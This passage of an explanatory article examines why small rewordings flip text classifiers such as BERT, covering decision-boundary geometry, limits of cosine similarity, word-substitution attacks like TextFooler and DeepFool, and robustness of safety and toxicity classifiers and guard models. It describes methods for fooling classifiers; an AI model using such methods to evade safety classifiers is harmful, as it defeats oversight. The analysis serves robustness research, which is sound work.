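# Why small changes in wording can flip a text classifier, and what embedding similarity misses

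## What does it mean for a reworded sentence to keep its label?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Such models are used to filter spam, sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and find toxic comments. For most of the past decade, researchers have tested them by replacing a word or two in a correctly classified sentence and checking whether the output changes, which it often does. A changed output is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. Replacing "lovely" with "lousy" in "The meal was lovely" changes the correct label from positive to negative, so the output should change too.

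### Scores, boundaries and embeddings

Most classifiers compute a number and then use it to choose a category. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a short review that calls a film "hokey" and its writing "second-rate", but also calls the film enjoyable, the cast "great" and the music a "nice touch". Their classifier reduces the review to six features, including the number of words on a list of positive words (three here), the number on a list of negative words (two), and the logarithm of the review's length. Each feature has a weight, which in this illustration is +2.5 for every positive word and −5.0 for every negative one. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score, z = w·x + b, of 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this score into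 a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels the review "positive".

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold, here a probability of 0.5, or equivalently z = 0. The review of the hokey film lies fairly close to it. Suppose the reviewer had called the cast "terrific" instead of "great", and "terrific" was missing from the list of positive words. The positive count would drop from three to two, lowering the score by 2.5 to −1.667 and the probability to 0.16. The output would flip to "negative", even though people reading both versions would see the same opinion.

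A modern classifier learns its features from data instead of relying on handwritten word lists. The early experiments usually tested BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space, and a final layer computes the score from that point. The embeddings used to compare two texts usually come from a different model than the classifier being tested. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

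The simplest embeddings are counts of neighbouring words. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in *Embeddings*, "digital" occurs near "data" 1,683 times, near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times. For "information" the counts are 3,982, 3,325 and 5, and for "cherry" they are 8, 2 and 442. Using only these counts, the cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. The cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996 because they occur near these words in similar proportions, even though they are not synonyms.

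### Similar, synonymous, same label

A reworded sentence can be similar to the original, have the same meaning, or have the same true label, which is the category that competent human readers give a text under the task's definition. These three properties are easy to confuse, and studies sometimes test one and report the result as if they had tested another.

Morris, Lifland et al. (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate the gap between similarity and meaning with a line of Shakespeare. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes only one word but makes a different comparison. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" changes many characters, yet a patient reader can still recover the original line.

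The same gap affects surveys of human readers. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, has a ready-made questionnaire on which people rate two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They therefore showed raters the original and reworded sentences and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. They proposed requiring an average of at least 4.

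Sameness of meaning comes in degrees. According to linguists' principle of contrast, which Jurafsky and Martin trace back to 1718, a difference in form always brings some difference in meaning. "Water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, but "H2O" would be odd in a hiking guide. "Innocent" and "naive" are close in sense, but only "innocent" is flattering. That last difference may be the only one that matters for a sentiment classifier.

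Keeping a sentence's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping its label. Suppose the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but, as Morris and colleagues note, can change the correct answer. Changing "a great film" to "a great song" changes the meaning, but both are praise. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built tests on this second pattern in *Beyond Accuracy*. They swapped place names in tweets addressed to airlines, so that a customer who wanted JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba now wanted it to be the first to fly to Canada. The swap should not change the sentiment, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test on 20.8% of the tweets when they ran it in late 2019.

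The same edit can keep the label in one task and change it in another. Place names don't affect the sentiment of a tweet, but they matter when the task is to spot duplicate questions. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but not if "England" becomes "Turkey" in the second. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an opposite example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the conclusion that we should have some outdoor activities. The conclusion still follows if "great" becomes "bad", because the second clause supports it. The swap would matter much more for judging sentiment.

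This is a problem for using a similarity score to judge whether a rewording keeps its label. The score depends only on the two texts, not on the task, so a single score for the England and Turkey sentences cannot be right for both sentiment and duplicate detection.

The difficulty remains even when the task is fixed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance measure aligned with the true labels if every input lies closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that does not. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one labelled example of each category, give every new input the label of the nearest example, and never be wrong. Their experiments used images of handwritten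 digits, but the argument holds for any similarity measure over inputs. The proof concerns only perfect alignment, so an imperfect measure may still be useful, though only experiments can determine how useful.

Recent work still confuses keeping a sentence's label with keeping its meaning. *LBA* (2026), which presents a method for fooling classifiers with few queries, describes a check in which ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of altered film reviews. The volunteers labelled LBA's reviews correctly more often than those of rival methods, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the method preserves "the original semantics". But their answers are evidence about the label, not the meaning. Changing "a great film" to "a great song" would pass the check because the sentiment is still positive, even though the meaning has changed.

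Other studies check only whether the label stays the same. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) treats an altered text as valid if human readers still classify it correctly. Because people also misclassify some of the unaltered originals, it compares their accuracy on the two sets. For *UNMASK* (2026), a single reviewer checked 100 minimally edited texts and judged that 94 had kept their labels.

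### Four possible outcomes

Here x is the original text, x′ is the altered text, f(x) is the classifier's output and o(x) is the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call o a labelling oracle and let it return "garbage" for inputs that fit no category. The oracle is an idealisation, which researchers approximate by asking several people. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label only if about 70% of the people they asked agreed on it.

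Assume that the classifier had the original right, so f(x) = o(x). The output then either flips or stays, and the true label either changes or stays, which makes four cases:

| | True label unchanged: o(x′) = o(x) | True label changed: o(x′) ≠ o(x) |
|---|---|---|
| **Output flips:** f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Model error: "Skip the film…" → "Skip the films…" | Correct response: "a riveting… ride" → "a baffling…" |
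| **Output stays:** f(x′) = f(x) | Correct stability: "Skip the film…" → "Skip the movie…" (invented) | Over-invariance: "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" → "Skip the soundtrack and buy the film" (invented) |

The two examples in the top row come from Morris and colleagues, who attacked a version of BERT trained on one-sentence film reviews. They used TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output flips, and a stricter variant of their own. One review advises readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's output from negative to positive (a caption in the paper reverses the direction, evidently by mistake). The plural slightly changes the meaning, but no reader would think the reviewer's opinion of the film had changed, so this flip is a model error.

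Another review credits Michael Apted and his collaborators with "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output went from positive to negative. A strict reader might call the new sentence meaningless, but if it has any sentiment, it is no longer praise, so the classifier was right to change its output. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point with a more obvious example, noting that changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful" reliably flips a sentiment classifier but reveals no weakness in it.

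Sometimes it is unclear whether a rewording has changed the correct label. BERT classified "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative (83.9%). After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT classified the sentence as positive (99.8%). If "just memorable" means "only just memorable", the verdict is about as lukewarm as before and the flip is an error. If it means "simply memorable", the sentence ends with a compliment and the flip is defensible, although the reviewer still calls the subject "a ho-hum affair". Careful readers could disagree about such pairs, so any count of model errors depends on how researchers treat them.

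Over-invariance is easy to overlook because the predicted label stays the same when it should change. In the invented example, the two sentences contain exactly the same words, but one pans the film and the other recommends it. The classifier with the word lists has to give them the same score because all its features are the same for both. More capable models can make the same kind of error. Chen and colleagues changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?", and BERT still classed it as a duplicate of a question about the main difference, with its confidence rising from 92.2% to 97.6%. They call such cases "obstinate" and the opposite errors, where the prediction changes but the correct label doesn't, "fickle". Training a model against one kind can make the other worse.

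The table is exact only if there are two categories and the original output was correct. With three categories, such as positive, neutral and negative, the output and the true label can both change and still disagree. A dataset's stored label is also not always a reliable guide to whether the original output was correct. One of ten reviews that Morris and colleagues drew at random says that missteps take a fascinating story and "send it down the path of the mundane". BERT classified it as positive, at 99.1%. The attacks start from reviews whose output matches the stored label, so the dataset presumably labels this one positive too, though many readers would call it a complaint. After two substitutions the output was negative, at 51.2%. If those readers are right, the attack succeeded by correcting the classifier's error.

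The place-name test belongs to the table's left column, where any flip is a failure. For the right column, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test items by hand, changing as little as possible, so that the true label changed. In one negative film review, the gags are "copious" but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. The edited review is positive, with "hilarious" gags and a "deep" connection.

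Gardner and colleagues distinguish the true decision boundary, where the true label o changes, from the model's, where its prediction f changes. Every model error and every case of over-invariance involves a text that falls on different sides of the two boundaries. The paper describes adversarial examples as almost the methodological opposite of its own edited sets, because an adversarial search looks for edits that change the model's prediction but not the true label. Gardner and colleagues preferred people to programs for the editing, arguing that rules for moving a text across the true boundary are hard to write because in most cases one would first need a model that could already do the task.

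## How can two sentences with nearly identical embeddings get opposite predictions?

A prediction flips when the original and altered texts lie on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary, which can happen however close together they are. A cosine similarity of 0.98 doesn't make this unlikely, partly because the texts are less close than 0.98 suggests, and partly because cosine similarity doesn't measure the direction in which the text moved.

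### How close is 0.98?

Most neural classifiers, including BERT, end in a linear step, which *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) calls the classification head. For two categories, this step computes the textbook formula f(z) = w·z + b, with z as an embedding instead of a list of word counts. The boundary is the flat surface where f(z) = 0.

Suppose that every embedding has length 1, which is common because programs often rescale embeddings before comparing them. The cosine of two embeddings u and v is then simply u·v, and the squared distance between them is

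‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ.

Two unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.20 apart, at an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Two unrelated texts whose embeddings are at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the "nearly identical" pair is about a seventh as far apart.

The next step is to find how far a text lies from the boundary. If a rewording shifts the embedding by r, the score changes by w·r. For a shift of a given length, this change is greatest when r points along w, and it then equals ‖w‖ × ‖r‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The shortest shift that brings the score to zero therefore has length |f(z)|/‖w‖, and this is the distance from z to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shift itself as −f(z)w/‖w‖². With more than two categories, they repeat the calculation for every rival category and take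 the smallest result. (An embedding of length 1 can move only over the surface of a sphere, so the nearest point it can actually reach may be somewhat further away.)

Suppose a classifier with ‖w‖ = 20 gives a sentence a score of +2, which means a 0.88 probability that it is positive. The sentence is 0.10 from the boundary. A rewording at cosine 0.98 is 0.20 away from the original sentence, so its score could be anything between −2 and +6. At that same cosine, the score stays at +2 if the embedding moves at right angles to w, but drops to −2, a probability of 0.12, if it moves directly against w.

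| Cosine | Distance | Angle | Largest possible change in score if ‖w‖ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 25.8° | 8.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 18.2° | 6.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 11.5° | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 8.1° | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 2.6° | 0.9 |

The distance between two embeddings depends on the square root of 1 minus their cosine, so it can be sizable even when the cosine is close to 1. For this classifier, a prediction with a score of +2 is guaranteed not to flip only when the cosine is above 0.995.

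### The price of telling close opposites apart

A linear classifier may need a weight vector w of length 20 to get difficult pairs right. Encoders often place sentences with opposite meanings close together because such sentences tend to share their topic and most of their words. Suppose two sentences with opposite true labels lie 0.20 apart, and the classifier correctly scores them +2 and −2. The score changes by 4 over a distance of 0.20, so its slope between them is 20. A linear classifier's slope cannot exceed ‖w‖ in any direction, so ‖w‖ must be at least 20.

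A linear classifier has the same w everywhere, so its score is just as steep around every other text. A shift of 0.10 against w takes any text with a score of +2 to the boundary, even if the shift comes from a rewording that no reader would think had changed the label. The steepness that helps the classifier separate close opposites also makes it sensitive to small changes that don't matter.

Halving both w and b changes the two scores to +1 and −1 and the slope to 10. This lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't move the boundary, so the sentences still get opposite predictions. Any flat boundary that separates two points 0.20 apart must lie within 0.10 of at least one of them, because their distances to it add up to at most 0.20.

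How many errors the steep slope causes in practice depends on the encoder and the shape of the boundary. Harmless rewordings cause errors only if they move the embedding along w. In an ideal embedding, only sentiment would affect position along w, so swapping in a synonym would move the text without changing its score. A better encoder could also place the two opposites further apart, so the classifier would not need a steep slope. And if the boundary is curved, the classifier can be steep between the two sentences and much gentler elsewhere. The trade-off may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that training against fickle errors can make obstinate ones worse, though their result has other possible explanations.

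Recent work on robustness still relies on the same ratio. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives the general form: a shift cannot flip the output if it is shorter than the margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant, up to a fixed factor. The margin is the winning category's lead over its closest rival, and the Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of shift. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) applies the linear version to a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system will read. It fixes ‖w‖ at 1, so the distance to the boundary is the threshold minus the score, and training aims to widen that gap. The resulting guarantee covers an adversary who adds a vector directly to the model's hidden state, but real attackers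 have to change the words, and a small change in wording may cause a large change in the hidden state.

### Close in one space, far apart in another

So far, the argument has put both sentences in a single space, but a similarity filter, the rule that accepts an altered text only if it is similar enough to the original, usually has its own encoder. Call the filter's embedding of a text s(x) and the classifier's z(x). A cosine of 0.98 means that s(x) and s(x′) are 0.20 apart, but it doesn't limit the distance between z(x) and z(x′). Such a limit would require a constant K such that the distance between z(x) and z(x′) is never more than K times the distance between s(x) and s(x′), and the usual training of the two encoders doesn't impose one. If the filter's encoder gives two texts the same embedding and the classifier's doesn't, no such K exists.

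A separate encoder is useful for describing groups of texts because its measurements don't depend on a particular classifier. For this reason, *Label Forensics* (2025), which tries to interpret the labels of classifiers whose inner workings are hidden, uses the general-purpose encoders Sentence-BERT and SimCSE to measure how tightly the typical texts for each label cluster. But because these encoders are independent of the classifier, it can still give different predictions to two texts that they place close together.

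Even within one network, two inputs that start close together may not stay close. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) works out how far a transformer, the type of network BERT is, can stretch the distance between two inputs. Self-attention, the operation that mixes information between the words of a text, can stretch distances without limit unless something limits the size of its inputs. With bounded inputs, the maximum stretch grows with the square root of the text's length. The maxima of successive layers multiply, so twelve layers that could each double a distance could together stretch it 4,096 times. Networks probably stretch most inputs far less than this, but a bound this loose can't rule out a large stretch for a particular sentence.

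Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, measured how single-word changes move a text in the classifier's own space. They attacked a recurrent network, a design older than BERT, that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their program replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and they recorded each text's distance from the boundary between the two classes, using negative numbers for texts that had crossed it. One positive review began at 1.56. Changing "great" to "smashing" brought it to 0.01, and changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" took it to −0.79. A negative review that called parts of a film "tedious" began at 2.45 and flipped after the program changed only that word to "wordy".

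These figures can also be used to check the distance formula, |f|/‖w‖. With two categories, the score f is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so dividing it by the distance should always give the same ‖w‖. For the film reviews, the result is about 2.1 at nearly every step, with small differences due to rounding. The exception is the endpoint of the "wordy" swap, where the table lists a distance of −1.89 and a probability of 40.21%. That probability implies a distance of −0.19, so the table probably has a misplaced decimal point.

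A slope of 2.1 is not steep in itself, but it can't be compared with the 20 above because these embeddings don't have length 1. The "smashing" swap didn't flip the prediction on its own, but it moved the review by at least 1.55, almost its whole distance to the boundary. The two words are near neighbours in the dictionary, but the classifier's encoder placed the two reviews far apart in the direction that determines the prediction.

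### Random shifts and chosen ones

At each step, Meng and Wattenhofer's program used the DeepFool method to find the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary. It then tried every synonym of the most influential word left in the text and kept the one that moved the text furthest towards that point. The program flipped 99.09% of the IMDB reviews that the recurrent network had classified correctly, replacing 2.97% of their words on average.

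Choosing the direction of a shift matters because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to w, and only about 1/√d of the shift's length lies along w. With 896 dimensions, that fraction is about 1/30. For the classifier with ‖w‖ = 20, a random shift of length 0.10 typically changes the score by about 0.07. A shift of the same length directly against w lowers it by 2.

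Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers, and for those whose boundaries curve only slightly, the random noise needed to flip the output is about √d times the distance to the boundary. For the sentence that is 0.10 from the boundary, that is about 3, more than the diameter of the sphere on which the embeddings lie. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the same scaling for linear classifiers under other kinds of noise, provided that the weight vector is chosen at random. If the noise and the weights favour the same few dimensions, much less noise can flip the output.

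An attacker with limited freedom can still do much better than chance. Fawzi and colleagues found that when an attacker can choose the best shift within a random subspace of m dimensions, the necessary length falls to about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, where d is the total number of dimensions. In a space of 896 dimensions, a subspace with just 1% of the dimensions reduces it from 30 times the distance to 10. A search over synonyms is restricted in a similar way, but its directions are hardly random. A sentiment classifier learns to respond to words such as "great" and "tedious", and the search replaces those words first.

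An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by any amount. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues flipped the predictions of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with shifts averaging only 0.19% of the length of the image's vector of pixel values. Someone rewording a sentence can only move between points that correspond to actual sentences, and there may be no sentence where the shortest prediction-flipping shift would end.

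Some researchers measure a text's distance to the decision boundary in edits. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual definition of slope does not directly apply to sequences of words, and describes an alternative based on Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained classifiers whose margin changes by at most one unit per edit, so the margin is a lower bound on the number of edits needed to change the prediction. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, they could prove that 38.80% of the articles would stay correctly classified after any one edit, and 13.93% after any two. The other articles aren't necessarily vulnerable, since the true number of edits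 needed may be higher than the bound. Levenshtein distance also ignores meaning, so changing "now" to "not" counts as a single edit.

*NLP Verification* (2024) instead starts with rewordings that are meant to keep a sentence's meaning. It embeds the sentence and several rewordings, draws a geometric shape around the resulting points, and tries to verify that the classifier gives the same output everywhere in the shape. The method's weakness is the mismatch between a region of space and the sentences it is supposed to represent, which the paper calls the embedding gap. A sentence with the opposite label can fall inside the shape, and a successful proof would then guarantee that the classifier mislabels it.

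### A reported collapse under embedding drift

The difference between random and chosen shifts helps in judging a more alarming result. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a toxicity classifier when developers update the language model that supplies its embeddings. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a dataset of about 1.8 million online comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. Two language models, Qwen-0.6B and the instruction-tuned Qwen-4B-Instruct, turned the comments into embeddings of 896 or 1,024 numbers, rescaled to length 1. For each model, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier of the kind described above, on 7,000 comments and tested it on 2,000.

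They simulated an update to the language models by disturbing the test embeddings and rescaling them back to length 1, and they left the classifier unchanged. One variant added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Another added the same vector, of length σ, to every embedding, and a third rotated all the embeddings.

Sahoo and colleagues mainly measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROC-AUC began between 0.85 and 0.90, fell to 0.4975 at σ = 0.028, and stayed near 0.50 as the drift increased. All three variants ended between about 0.46 and 0.52. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. They concluded that retraining safety classifiers should be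 mandatory after every model update.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the 1 degree or so that they state. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.60. It is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the cosine with the original drops to 0.86. The stated 1 degree fits the variant that adds one fixed vector of length 0.02.

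A large loss of accuracy under a 31-degree disturbance would not be very surprising, but the calculation Sahoo and colleagues offer as an explanation predicts a modest one. They assume a typical score of 1 and a weight vector of length √896. At σ = 0.02, the noise in the score then has a standard deviation of 0.6. A score of 1 is 1.67 standard deviations from zero, so the noise would flip about 5% of such predictions. At σ = 0.028 it would flip about 12%, while reducing the classifier to random guessing would require flipping half.

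The sudden drop is also hard to explain. The researchers report that AUC falls by less than 5% for σ below 0.01. With a linear classifier, the noise in the score is proportional to σ, so it is 2.8 times as large at σ = 0.028 as at 0.01. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, and AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.855 at σ = 0.01, it should still be about 0.72 at 0.028.

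The fixed-vector variant raises the most serious doubt. Adding the same vector v to every embedding adds the same number, w·v, to every score. This can ruin accuracy by pushing nearly all the comments to one side of the threshold, but it doesn't change their order, and AUC depends only on order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards changes the order very slightly. A classifier with an AUC of 0.90 should therefore stay close to 0.90, yet the reported figure is near 0.50. Perhaps the code did something that the formulas don't describe. The researchers point readers to their code, so others could check.

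The paper also has smaller problems. It lists a single random seed and gives no error bars. It reports 51.7% accuracy under drift and confident errors on 38.4% of all test comments, which would make about 80% of the errors confident, not 72%. The finding that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate comes from comparing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, so size could account for the difference. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that their simulated drift may not resemble the effects of real updates.

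### What real updates did

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones in four base models of the Qwen and Llama families. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two updated versions of its base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training on a stronger system's outputs.

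Between a base model and its reasoning successor, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. In a preliminary run, which Tsatsos documented less fully, the cosine between a prompt's activations in the two models averaged between 0.79 and 0.96, or angles of 38 to 16 degrees. The successors therefore moved prompts by roughly as much as the simulated noise moved comments, but the probes' performance did not collapse.

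A shift at right angles to w doesn't change the score. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds, and the line between their centres turned 30 degrees away from w, the probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the available separation. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the score, though this is tentative with only four model families. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one based on whether the prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

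*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found much the same for probes that classify statements as true or false. A probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B was 95.82% accurate on statements about cities when applied to the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.90% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version.

Real updates can still cause serious failures when they also change the classifier. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes fine-tuning three guard models (classifiers that judge whether a prompt or response is safe) on harmless data. The refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero, and all of its outputs became ambiguous.

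A classifier's predictions can change even when its AUC barely does. At the probes' default threshold, Tsatsos's probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. On the reasoning models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, even though the AUC for telling those prompts from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042. The update preserved much of the prompts' ranking but moved their scores relative to the threshold, which changed the output for many prompts.

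## What do embedding similarity scores measure, and why do opposites score high?

The encoder in a similarity filter places two texts close together if they are alike in the ways its training rewarded. Most training rewards grouping texts on the same subject. Opposites are usually about the same subject and share most of their words, so they tend to score high.

### Words that keep the same company

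Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learns word embeddings by predicting neighbouring words instead of counting them. In its best-known version, the program reads a large collection of text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. Words that predict the same neighbours end up with similar vectors.

"Good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts, such as "a good film" and "a bad film". Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call this the distributional paradox of antonyms. "Happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day", so a method that learns from contexts treats them as similar. An antonym can even be closer to a word than a synonym is, because "good" and "bad" go with almost any noun, while "exquisite" goes with far fewer.

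A language model can still represent that two words are opposites. Diera and Scherp gave three models pairs of words in short phrases such as "A and B are connected", and trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell apart synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words. Antonyms were the easiest to recognise in all three models and synonyms the hardest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest, accuracy averaged 91% for antonyms and 72% for synonyms across the model's layers. But the models processed both words together, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas cosine similarity compares two embeddings computed separately and uses no such classifier.

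One remedy is to correct the word vectors after training. Mrkšić and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, started from existing vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Their program moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties, which use the distance d = 1 − cosine:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), which reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles.
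- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is d, which reaches zero when they point the same way.
- For each word and its original near neighbours, there is a penalty if they drift further apart than they were.

The third penalty preserves what the vectors had already captured, and it also pulls along words that aren't on either list.

Counter-fitting depends on its lists, and many changes that matter don't involve a listed antonym. The attack program TextFooler picks its candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors and still replaced "riveting" with "baffling". Each word also has the same vector in every context, so the vectors can't show whether replacing "hardly" with "just" changes the verdict of a particular review. "Not" has no antonym for counter-fitting to push it away from. Even perfect word vectors wouldn't guarantee accurate similarity scores for whole sentences.

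### How sentence encoders learn what is similar

A sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT uses a transformer to produce a vector for each word or word fragment in a text, then usually averages them into one vector. Its developers tune the network so that the cosine between two of these averaged vectors is useful for comparing the texts.

One kind of tuning uses graded ratings. People score pairs of sentences for how much their meanings overlap, and training adjusts the network until the cosines match the scores. The other kind, contrastive training, uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. For a text with embedding u_i whose partner has embedding v_i, a common form of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

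L_i = −log [ exp(cos(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u_i, v_j)/τ) ].

The sum covers the partners of all the texts in the batch, and τ is a small constant, often about 0.05. The loss is low when a text is much closer to its own partner than to the other partners.

Those other partners are mostly random texts on other subjects. Suppose a hotel review has a cosine of 0.80 with its paraphrase and 0.20 with each of 63 unrelated texts. With τ = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0004, so training would barely change the encoder. Adding a review that says the opposite about the same hotel, at a cosine of 0.78, raises the loss to about 0.5, and training would start to push it away from the original review. Developers call such an example a hard negative. Without hard negatives, an encoder can do very well at this task just by recognising the subject.

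An embedding model's training pairs determine which texts it scores as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two are worded so differently.

### One changed word in a long text

Averaging causes a second problem, which a toy model makes easy to see. Take a sentence of n different words whose vectors all have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and let the sentence vector s be their average. Replace one word with another whose cosine to it is c and which is at right angles to all the rest. The dot product of the old and new sentence vectors is (n − 1 + c)/n², and each vector has a squared length of 1/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

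cos(s, s′) = (n − 1 + c)/n = 1 − (1 − c)/n.

| Words in the text | Near-synonym (c = 0.7) | Unrelated word (c = 0) | Exactly opposite vector (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In a five-word sentence, swapping in the near-synonym scores 0.14 higher than swapping in the unrelated word. In a 50-word text the gap is 0.014, and any single swap scores at least 0.96, even if the new word's vector points exactly opposite to the old one's. A filter with a high similarity threshold would accept all these swaps.

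If k of the n words change, the cosine becomes 1 − k(1 − c)/n. When the new words are unrelated to the old ones (c = 0), this is the share of words that stayed the same. So in the toy model, a similarity threshold mainly limits how much of the text an attacker can change, and does little to restrict which words they change or what the new ones mean.

Unlike in the toy model, word vectors in real encoders are not at right angles, and if they all share a common component, the cosines will be even higher. In a transformer, each word's vector also depends on the other words, so inserting "not" can shift every vector in the sentence. A single swap may therefore move a real embedding much more or much less than the formula predicts.

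*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example surprisingly close to the toy model. It uses SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to compare versions of a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, which says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The negated version therefore scored higher than the one that strengthened the claim.

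Inserting k new words into an n-word sentence, instead of swapping one, gives a score of √(n/(n + k)). For a 44-word sentence, that is about 0.99 for one inserted word and 0.98 for two, so adding "very well" lowers the score more than adding "not". This one sentence was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often negated sentences score higher.

### Tests on opposites

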